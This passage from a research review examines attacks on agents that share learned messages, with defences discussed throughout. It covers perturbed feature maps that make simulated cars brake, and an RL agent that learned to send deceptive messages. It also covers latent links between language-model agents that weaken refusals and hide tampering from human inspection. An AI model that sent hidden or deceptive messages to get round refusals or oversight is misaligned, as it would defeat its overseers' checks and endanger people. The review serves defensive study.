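| V2VNet, with medians | 82.1 → 12.8 | 87.1 → 67.7 | 90.8 → 86.3 |
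| V2VNet, with a softened median | 82.2 → 21.5 | 89.7 → 61.4 | 92.5 → 85.0 |

Using medians made the system more robust but lowered ordinary precision by about two points with six cars, because a median discards more information than an average. This could matter most for an object that only one car can see, which is the kind of object that sharing is meant to reveal. If four cars' features show an empty stretch of road and the fifth's show a child there, a median may drop the child.

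More attackers do more damage, especially if they plan together. With four cars, two attackers cut precision to 28.3 when they computed their perturbations jointly and to 39.0 when they worked separately. Three attackers cut it to 12.1 jointly and 24.3 separately.

Under a strong enough attack, a car would do better to ignore the other cars' messages. Yu and colleagues tested groups of five cars, two of them malicious, on another dataset, with a looser overlap requirement of 50%. V2VNet's precision was 80.7 without an attack and 17.0 with one. A car using only its own sensors scored 56.4.

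### What a shared encoder gives away

The attackers in these experiments knew the weights of F and G. Tu and colleagues also tested an attacker who didn't, and who instead computed perturbations on a substitute pair, F′ and G′. The substitute had the same design and training data as the real system, but its features were arranged differently, and the perturbations barely worked.

They then let the attacker intercept messages. The attacker could not see the sensor readings behind them, so it could not train F′ to copy F's output for each input. The researchers trained F′ alongside a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real messages from the substitute's. F′ had to help detect objects and produce messages that the discriminator could not tell from real ones. This gradually aligned its features with those of F. The table gives average precision with two agents.

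| Attacker's knowledge | Table-top cameras | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66.3 | 82.2 |
| Substitute trained separately | 66.2 | 81.3 |
| Substitute aligned by means of intercepted messages | 42.6 | 72.5 |
| Real weights | below 1 | 7.6 |

For the cars, the attack took away 0.9 points without alignment, 9.7 with it and 74.6 with the real weights. Differing representations therefore protected the cars a lot, but an attacker could remove part of that protection just by listening.

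Real fleets may not have this protection. Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* that a manufacturer or service provider typically trains one model centrally and installs it in every car, so that the features are aligned and every car can decode them. Anyone who owns or breaks into one car then has the weights used by all the others. The attacker doesn't need a perturbation that transfers between different networks, because the source and target networks are the same.

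Cars with different networks can cooperate too, if extra layers translate each network's features into a common space. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this translation stops an attack on HEAL, one such system. They tried to make a receiver see another vehicle in a slightly wrong place. The attack succeeded 87.5% of the time when the receiver and attacker had different types of network, and 73.3% when they had the same type.

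The result is better evidence about some attacks than others. Zhang and colleagues built their false features to resemble those of a real vehicle in the wrong place, and any useful translation has to preserve a vehicle's position. A perturbation that exploits a quirk of one network might not survive translation, but an attacker who can encode a false scene in the shared representation doesn't need such a quirk.

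### Moving a car by half a metre

Later attacks on cooperative driving make smaller changes that are harder to notice. Zhang and colleagues shift a vehicle that the receiver can already see by at most half a metre per frame. Their attack works as follows:

1. The attacker chooses a vehicle close to the victim, usually in the next lane.
2. A program places a 3D model of a car at the false position and calculates what a lidar would record there.
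3. The ordinary encoder turns this imaginary scan into features.
4. The attacker multiplies these features, usually by 2 or 3, so that they outweigh the honest cars' features for the true position.
5. A small trained network adjusts the result, and the attacker sends it.

The whole process takes about 36 milliseconds, short enough to repeat for every frame. Multiplying the features can counteract dilution, but very large values distort the detected box.

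The attack moved the detected box close enough to the false position in 75% to 94% of cases, depending on the network that combined the messages. These tests used single frames from simulated drives and shifts of 0.5 to 2 metres. On data from real vehicles, the attack succeeded in 76% of cases.

A single shift of half a metre is harmless, but the victim's software also tracks each vehicle and predicts where it will go. If a neighbouring car seems to drift sideways for three frames, the software may predict that it is about to change lanes. Zhang and colleagues ran the attack in a driving simulator in which the victim reacted to what it detected. The victim braked on a clear road in 9 of 12 runs and lost about half its speed within a second on average. In another test, the attacker made a stopped vehicle in the victim's lane appear to be outside it, and the victim braked dangerously late in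 4 of 10 runs.

These results come from small numbers of simulated runs with academic software, and the attack requires a suitable vehicle near the victim. Commercial systems may also have unpublished defences. Still, the simulations show how an error too small to matter in one frame can change what a car does.

### Teams that learn their own signals

The driving systems learn to detect objects. In other systems, agents use reinforcement learning to learn both what to do and what to tell each other. Nobody defines what their messages mean, so a person who reads one can't easily judge whether it is true.

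In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained cooperative teams on three grid-world tasks. In two, six agents had to visit every free cell of an area, and only the first agent to reach a cell earned a reward for it. In the third, 16 agents had to reach their own goals without blocking one another. The researchers then replaced one agent with a self-interested one, which learned to maximise only its own reward while the rest of the team stayed fixed.

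| Task | Team member's reward before | Team member's reward after | Self-interested agent, silent | Self-interested agent, sending messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting all cells | 67.1 | 45.6 | 45.5 | 103.7 |
| Visiting cells on one side | 52.9 | 34.8 | 27.6 | 90.9 |
| Reaching goals | 29.1 | 8.9 | 17.8 | 37.7 |

Sending messages raised the self-interested agent's reward by 112% to 229%. To find out what it was sending, the researchers trained a decoder on the cooperative agents' messages. The decoder produced accurate maps of the cells each sender had visited from those messages, but false maps from the self-interested agent's messages. This agent learned to deceive the others because they were competing for the same cells, even though nobody had rewarded it for deception. In a version of the task without such competition, its messages made no difference.

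When the team resumed training with the self-interested agent present, it recovered most or nearly all of what it had lost, and the self-interested agent ended up earning less than its teammates. A deployed team whose weights no longer change could not recover this way.

In *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker to harm a team of three predators hunting prey in a game. The attacker controlled the messages of one predator, which still moved as normal. At the start of training, these messages were close to random noise and the team did about as well as before. By the end, the team's total reward had fallen by 40% in one version of the game and 33% in another.

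Neither of these attackers produces adversarial examples in the strict sense. Blumenkamp and Prorok set no limit on how far a message could depart from the truth, and Xue and colleagues penalised large changes but did not forbid them.

In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) set a limit on the attacker and ask which messages it should change, for which agent, and when. The attacker knows the team's weights and alters some of the messages that one agent receives. It computes the gradient of a loss with respect to every incoming message and chooses those with the largest gradients. The gradient totals also indicate which agent to attack and when.

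In 29 of 30 scenarios, choosing messages this way did at least as well as choosing them at random. The full method, which also chose the agent and the moment, improved on earlier attacks in about half of the scenarios.

The timing of attacks made a large difference in a game where up to 20 cars cross four junctions and can only stop or go. Games without an attack averaged 0.14 collisions. Attacks timed by one rule changed the victim's action at every attacked step, but collisions averaged only about 0.17 per game, presumably because stopping or going made little difference at those moments. Attacking when the victim strongly preferred one action raised the average to as high as 22.

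The form of the messages also mattered. Those 22 collisions occurred when the cars shared their observations directly. When they had instead learned to communicate with four signals, no attack caused more than 0.67 collisions per game. Standen and colleagues suggest making such systems safer still by replacing every incoming message with the nearest valid signal. Neighbouring signals in the cars' vocabulary are 2 apart, so this would undo any change shorter than 1. An attacker would then have to replace one signal with another, which the defence would not detect.

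Some attacks helped the team. In a navigation game, altering messages on a quarter of the steps raised the reward from 1.56 to about 2.0. The team had evidently not learned the best way to play, so pushing an agent away from its preferred action was not always harmful.

### Are encryption and signatures enough?

Encryption stops outsiders from reading messages, and a digital signature proves which car sent a message and that nobody has altered it on the way. Many attacks would fail against a system with both. For example, the attacker who intercepted messages to align a substitute network could not have read them.

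Neither encryption nor signing checks whether a message is true. Tao and colleagues describe a car owner who alters the car's feature maps to clear traffic out of the way, and a hacker who breaks into someone else's car. In both cases, the car encrypts and signs the false message as usual. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about their attack, which changes only the attacker's own data and uses a valid identity. A car with a fooled sensor also signs its message correctly.

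Special hardware could prove that a car is running unmodified software. Zhang and colleagues consider this unsuitable because it requires dedicated chips and delays messages that must arrive within a fraction of a second. The hardware would also not detect false sensor input, because the software would be working as intended.

Most of the defences below still need authentication. A system that follows the majority, or records which senders have been unreliable, must verify that five messages come from five different cars. Otherwise one attacker could pretend to be several cars.

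### Training on corrupted messages

Tu and colleagues tried adversarial training, adding the perturbations to messages instead of sensor readings. It worked much better than it usually does for images. The table gives average precision with four cars.

| Attackers during training | No attack | 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 3 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9 | 52.3 | 28.3 | 12.1 |
| 1 | 90.1 | 90.0 | 82.0 | 75.3 |
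| 2 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 88.9 | 88.3 |
| 3 | 89.6 | 89.5 | 88.9 | 88.5 |

Training against three attackers almost removed the effect of the attack, even when every car but the receiver was malicious. It lowered precision by less than half a point when there was no attack. The receiver has an advantage over an image classifier because its own features are intact and several cars often see the same object.

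The result holds for changes of up to 0.1 to each number, the limit used in training. Sun and colleagues trained agents against attackers who could replace whole messages, and these agents did no better under attack than agents with no defence. Small perturbations leave most of a message's content in place for a network to recover, but a replaced message may contain no accurate information.

Xue and colleagues put a filter in front of the receiver instead. One network detects suspicious messages and another tries to reconstruct the originals. The filter restored most of the predators' lost reward. When the researchers kept it fixed and let the attacker train against it, the reward fell again by about 30% in one version of the game and 20% in the other. As with defences for image classifiers, testing against an attacker that hadn't adapted to the defence had overstated its strength. The researchers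 then trained a population of attackers and filters against each other, which raised the team's expected reward by 2% and 11% compared with a single filter.

### Checking whether senders agree

Another approach compares what different cars report and excludes any that disagree. In tests by Tao and colleagues, four such checks caught Tu and colleagues' original attack every time, because the attack disrupts so many detections at once.

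More selective attacks often get through. Three of the four checks stopped only 12% to 18% of attempts to insert a false object using an earlier targeted method. The fourth, called CAD, stopped 83.5%. It requires cars to share maps of the areas they see as free or occupied, and it compares the maps for contradictions. These maps also show where few cars have a clear view, so Tao and colleagues designed an attack that learns to place false objects there. CAD stopped only 32.0% of those attempts. Its success rate against attempts to hide a real object fell less, from 90.1% to 78.2%.

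*GLST* (2026) describes two other ways for attackers to avoid disagreement. One keeps the altered features similar to features from honest agents. The other leaves the features alone and falsifies the sender's position, so the receiver misaligns the maps.

The half-metre shifts are also hard to catch by comparison, because the true and false boxes mostly overlap. CAD detected 5% to 13% of them in driving scenarios. Checks that compare whole feature maps did little better than chance, detecting 4% to 9% at a threshold that also flags 5% of cases without an attack. The attack changes well under 1% of the map, too little to stand out when the whole map is compared.

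Zhang and colleagues therefore propose comparing the features only around objects that could affect the car's route. This caught 58% to 84% of attacks in simulated scenarios and about half of those on data from real vehicles. An attacker can avoid most detections by not amplifying the features, but the false position then prevails less often.

Unlike most agreement checks, the method of Yu and colleagues doesn't assume that the receiver's own view is correct. It splits the cars into two groups, combines the messages within each group, and checks whether the detected objects match those in the last trusted frame. Honest groups typically have a similarity of about 0.8, while groups under attack rarely exceed 0.3. Each car in a matching group gets a point, but a malicious car never gets one because it makes any group it joins fail the check.

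We can also estimate the number of attackers from the share of groups that match. A randomly chosen group excludes any given attacker with probability one half, so it excludes all k of them with probability about 2⁻ᵏ. If one group in eight matches, there are probably three attackers.

With five cars, the method found every malicious car, even when there were four. When there were two, it also wrongly flagged 6% of the honest cars. Excluding the flagged cars in that case raised V2VNet's precision from 17.0 to 68.9, compared with 80.7 without an attack. The method depends on the first frame being correct. Yu and colleagues also tested it only on standard gradient attacks, which change many detections suddenly. A vehicle that moves half a metre between frames would probably still count as a match.

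### A guarantee that depends on the majority

Sun and colleagues support their defense with a proof instead of a test. They train a policy to act on a few randomly chosen messages at a time. In use, the agent runs this policy on every subset of messages of that size and takes the most common action, or the median if the actions are numbers, such as speeds.

Suppose an agent receives nine messages and its policy uses two at a time, which gives 36 possible pairs. If two messages are corrupt, 21 pairs are still clean, so the median action lies between actions that clean pairs produce. If three are corrupt, only 15 pairs are clean, which is less than half, and this guarantee no longer holds. A policy that uses one message at a time can tolerate up to four corrupt messages, but it has less information to act on. When the agent chooses from a list of actions, the guarantee also requires the winning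 action to get more votes than the number of pairs that contain a corrupt message, which is 15 when two messages are corrupt.

The guarantee holds no matter how much the attacker changes a message, so it needs no perturbation budget. In tests on two simulated tasks, with nine and ten agents, the method performed about as well with one or two attackers as with none, and with three attackers it still beat the alternatives. Undefended agents sometimes did worse under attack than agents that did not communicate.

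An action between two safe actions is not always safe. If honest messages are split between 40 and 50 miles an hour, 45 is probably fine. But if they are split between passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right, the median action may be to drive into it.

The defences tolerate different shares of corrupt senders, under different conditions:

| Defence | Corrupt senders tolerated | Condition |
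|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Tu and colleagues) | 3 of 3, in tests | Changes no larger than those in training |
| Comparison with the previous frame (Yu and colleagues) | 4 of 5 cars, possibly including the receiver, in tests | A correct first frame and an attack that changes many detections |
| Voting over subsets (Sun and colleagues) | Fewer than half, proved; 2 of 9 if the policy uses pairs | Honest messages that support good actions |

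Majority voting works best when senders make independent mistakes, which is less likely when they share an encoder. If a pattern on the back of a van misleads the encoder in one car, it may also mislead the encoder in every other car that sees the van. Most of the messages could then be wrong even though nobody has tampered with them, and the misled cars would outvote any car that used a different network and read the scene correctly.

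## What changes when language-model agents exchange internal states instead of text?

Cars share feature maps because raw sensor data take too much bandwidth. Language models that work in groups have a similar reason to share internal representations, since text is slow to produce. In a typical group, a planner writes a plan, a critic writes comments on it, and a solver reads both. With latent communication, the sender instead passes on numbers from its internal calculations, and the receiver continues from them. People can no longer read the message, which often passes through a trained component that developers may never have tested for safety.

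### What the agents send

A language model passes each token's embedding through a series of layers. A layer's output for a token is called an activation or hidden state. Each layer also stores two vectors for every token, a key and a value, in the attention cache. To generate the next token, the model compares the current position with the stored keys and takes a weighted mix of the matching values.

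*Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of 18 works, finds that agents mainly exchange embeddings, hidden states or caches. Of these, caches contain the most information. A receiver that can use the sender's cache may continue as if it had read the sender's text itself.

Communicating in text takes time because the sender has to generate it one token at a time and the receiver then has to process it. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) timed two small models answering multiple-choice questions together. When the models used text, an answer took 1,596 milliseconds on average, including 1,312 for the sender to write an 80-token message. When the sender passed its cache instead, an answer took 445 milliseconds, including 90 to convert the cache. The receiver took 308 milliseconds working alone.

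Text also omits information that internal states can carry. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits, while a single hidden state can contain thousands of numbers. When a model outputs one word, the message loses the alternatives and their probabilities. The extra information in a larger message helps only if the receiver can use it.

### How one model's numbers enter another

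In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, Ramesh and Li (2025) pause the receiving model partway through its calculation, replace its activation for the last token with the sending model's, and let it continue. In one test, the sender read "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens" and the receiver had to name the country Alice was in. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model answered 2% of such questions correctly without communication, 77% with text and 83% with activations. A single copy given both prompts answered 86% correctly.

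For two different models, Ramesh and Li can first convert the activation with a matrix W. They run the same sentences through both models and choose W to minimise the average of

‖z − Wy‖²

where y is the sender's activation for a sentence and z is the receiver's. The matrix improved some results and worsened others.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) presents LatentMAS, which avoids most of the translation problem by using copies of one model. Each agent feeds its last hidden state back in as its next input instead of choosing a word, for up to 80 steps. A fixed matrix calculated from the model's weights first converts the hidden state into the form of an input. The next agent places the previous agent's whole cache in front of its own, and only the last agent writes text.

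Cache-to-Cache connects different models through a trained network called a fuser. At layer n, the receiver's new cache is

Cₙ + Fₙ(Cₙ, Sₘ)

where Cₙ is its own cache, Sₘ is the sender's cache at the matching layer m, and Fₙ is the fuser for that layer. The fuser adds to the receiver's cache instead of overwriting it, and a learned gate switches off the addition at layers where it doesn't help. Both models stay frozen, meaning that their weights don't change. Training adjusts only the fuser, so that the receiver predicts the reference answers.

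| System | What the sender passes on | Reported gain over agents that use text |
|---|---|---|
| Ramesh and Li | One activation | Up to 27% more accurate, with less than a quarter of the computation |
| LatentMAS, Zou and colleagues | The whole cache, between copies of one model | 2.8% to 4.6% more accurate on average, 70.8% to 83.7% fewer tokens, about 4 times as fast |
| Cache-to-Cache, Fu and colleagues | The cache, through a trained fuser | About 3.1% to 5.4% more accurate, 2.5 times as fast |

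The 27% is a relative gain, from 37% to 47% accuracy on one set of 100 logic questions. On school maths problems, exchanging activations gave 64% accuracy, compared with 75% for a text debate. The LatentMAS paper's headline figure of 14.6% compares the system with a single model rather than with agents that exchange text. The savings in time and tokens are larger and more consistent than the gains in accuracy.

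### Does the receiver use the message?

Accuracy can rise for reasons other than the sender's message. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested this in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* by giving the receiver the cache from a different question. In LatentMAS with Qwen models, the swap changed accuracy on standard tests by less than 2.8 points, the gain over text that Zou and colleagues had reported. On medical exam questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but swapping it lowered accuracy by only 0.4. The receiver evidently benefited from having a well-formed cache, whichever question it came from.

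The result was different when only the sender knew the facts needed for the answer. The receiver answered every question correctly with the right cache, compared with 23% to 25% when the sender had seen irrelevant facts. When the receiver got a cache from another example, about 64% of its answers matched that example's facts. So the cache can carry specific facts, and the receiver often uses them even when they are wrong.

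*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) also found mixed effects. On a set of maths problems, the LatentMAS message raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 15.0 points, but even a message from a different problem raised it by 8.3 points. Cheng and colleagues tested Cache-to-Cache by giving the facts only to the sender, and detected no transfer of specific content through its published fuser.

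These audits matter for safety as well as accuracy because they show that an internal message can change a receiver's behavior even when the change depends little on the message's specific content. A developer who checks only whether a link improves test scores may miss its other effects.

### Harmless training, fewer refusals

In September 2026, three researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany measured one such effect. Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026), in *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, connected frozen models whose developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests. A link f converts the sender's hidden states h into vectors z = f(h), which the receiver takes in alongside the original question q. Training adjusts only the link, to minimise the average of

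−log p(y | q, z)

where p is the probability that the receiver gives to the reference answer y. The training data were 1,904 maths examples, with nothing harmful among them.

They tested three arrangements:

- two agents, each with about 3 billion parameters;
- a chain of a planner, a refiner and a solver, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters each;
- two expert models that both report to an 8-billion-parameter summariser.

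Harmful compliance is the average score, from 0 to 100, on four sets of harmful requests. A higher score means the system fulfilled more of them. Each cell shows the result with text, then with trained links.

| Arrangement | Harmful compliance | Maths accuracy | Tokens used | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 4.4 → 31.1 | 51.5% → 65.3% | 729 → 511 | 2.65 → 1.96 |
| Chain of three | 3.2 → 31.7 | 58.3% → 59.5% | 1,042 → 501 | 2.30 → 1.84 |
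| Two experts and a summariser | 12.5 → 20.8 | 80.6% → 76.8% | 1,123 → 532 | 8.44 → 3.34 |

Anyone who looked only at the last three columns would probably have preferred the links. Compliance rose, but not in every case. With two experts and a summariser, the score on one of the four sets of requests fell from 18.8 to 11.8.

Most of the change occurred at the start of the reply. In the two-agent system, the probability that the receiver opened with a refusal was 0.84 with text and 0.29 with the trained link. With an untrained link it was 0.94, so unfamiliar vectors alone did not suppress refusals. The receiver could still refuse, since harmful compliance fell from 31.1 to 1.6 when the researchers forced its reply to begin with "Sorry".

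Huzaifa and colleagues suggest that the training rewards the link between agents for completing tasks but not for preserving refusals. The link may therefore learn to send vectors that push the receiving agent towards answering any request.

The paper's own comparison suggests that this is only part of the cause, and that the way a link is trained matters as well as the data. The researchers also trained links on harmless maths by reinforcement learning, which scores the system's own answers instead of making it imitate reference answers. This method didn't reward refusing either, yet harmful compliance was only 7.9, 19.6 and 5.7 in the three arrangements, and maths accuracy was higher than with the first method.

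### A second study with other links

The closest study to a replication so far is *Latent-in-the-Middle* by Baser, Jain and colleagues (November 2026). It tests links that convert one model's cache for use by another, with models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers sent plain harmful requests, with no attacker, through 24 combinations of models, link types and training text. The share of requests that the receiver fulfilled rose significantly in 13 combinations, by up to 24.6 percentage points. In seven of those 13, it also significantly exceeded the sender's own rate, so the receiver was not simply inheriting a weaker model's behaviour.

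Four of the eight links between Llama models instead made the receiver safer, by up to 15.8 points. Only two of these improvements remained when the receiver picked its words with some randomness rather than always picking the most likely one.

The designers fitted these links to reproduce the receiver's own cache as closely as possible, so a reward for completing tasks can't explain the lost refusals here. Conversion errors more likely caused them, by affecting what the model uses to decide whether to refuse. Such errors could make the receiver either more or less likely to refuse, which would fit the mixed results for Llama.

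### Repairing the links

Deliberate tampering with the links raised harmful compliance further, to an average of 70.3 across the nine cases that Huzaifa and colleagues later tried to repair. Their repair retrains only the links and leaves the models unchanged. The training alternates between harmful requests, where complying lowers the reward, and maths questions, where a correct answer raises it.

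After repair, average harmful compliance was 4.8, compared with 27.9 for the links trained only on harmless data. Maths accuracy was almost unchanged, at 67.4% compared with 67.2% originally, but accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 36.4% to 33.6%.

The repair used harmful requests from AdvBench, which is also one of the four test sets, so the drop in compliance on that set partly reflects exposure to similar requests during the repair. Compliance also fell on the other three. The researchers repaired only links that someone had tampered with, so they have not shown how well the method works on links that became unsafe through ordinary training. They measured usefulness only with maths and science questions, which would not reveal whether the system had started refusing harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

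Baser and colleagues instead trained a small network at the receiver to adjust the incoming cache so that the receiver replies as it would have after reading the text itself. With an ordinary sender, one link between Ministral models raised the share of harmful requests fulfilled from 25.0% to 35.0%. The correction lowered it to 20.4%, and the receiver refused barely more harmless requests than before.

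### How a bad link differs from an adversarial example

A link that accidentally weakens refusals does not fit the definition of an adversarial example. It changes the function f but leaves the input x, the harmful request, word for word the same. Nobody meant to cause an error, and no perturbation budget limits what the link may send. The link also affects every request that passes through it.

Tampering with a link during training is closer to what NIST calls poisoning. Altering an internal message while the agents are running is a representation-space attack. The altered message is an adversarial example only if the change is small and the right response stays the same. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind* that an attacker with access to a system's internals could alter such messages to make the agents fail tasks they otherwise solved, with nothing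 unusual in the visible prompts or messages.

In these cases, as with adversarial examples, the receiver computes directly with a learned representation and has no independent way to check it. When Cheng and colleagues swapped caches, the receiver usually answered from the wrong facts. The arbitrary vectors from the untrained link left refusals intact, but optimised vectors did not, even though the optimisation had a different goal. This resembles the difference between random noise and an adversarial perturbation.

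A link also gives up the protection that mismatched representations normally provide, because its purpose is to translate between them.

### Channels that people can read

A person or a filter can inspect text. Liu calls this advantage decisive for debugging and safety reviews, and describes a common compromise in which agents exchange internal states for intermediate work and use text wherever people need to check the result. Zou and colleagues added a debugging mode to LatentMAS that converts its internal states into words. Such a translation helps only if it includes whatever influenced the receiving agent.

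Text can also stop small disturbances. Suppose a sender's score is 5.0 for the word "left" and 3.0 for "right". A disturbance that moves each score by 0.5 still leaves "left" on top, so if the sender picks the highest-scoring word, the receiver gets the same message. A hidden state would have passed the disturbance on to the receiver. Rounding messages to the nearest valid signal, which Standen and colleagues proposed for the simulated cars, works the same way. Neither method protects against a disturbance large enough to change the word or signal.

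Attacks can still spread when agents exchange text or images that people can inspect. An agent that mistakes text in a web page or email for a command may pass it on to others. *Agent Smith* (2024) describes a simulation in which one image could jailbreak up to a million agents that process both pictures and text, with the number of affected agents growing exponentially. If that number doubled every round, a single affected agent would become more than a million after 20 rounds. A person who inspected the image could not tell from its appearance how a network would respond to it.

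All the measurements of latent communication here come from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, most of them much smaller. Connecting models this way requires access to their internals, which ordinary commercial interfaces do not provide, as Ramesh and Li acknowledge. An outside user therefore can't normally alter an internal message, although whoever runs the system or supplies a link might be able to. Harmless training can remove refusals without any attacker, but the evidence for this in links trained on tasks comes from one research group and one set of maths examples.
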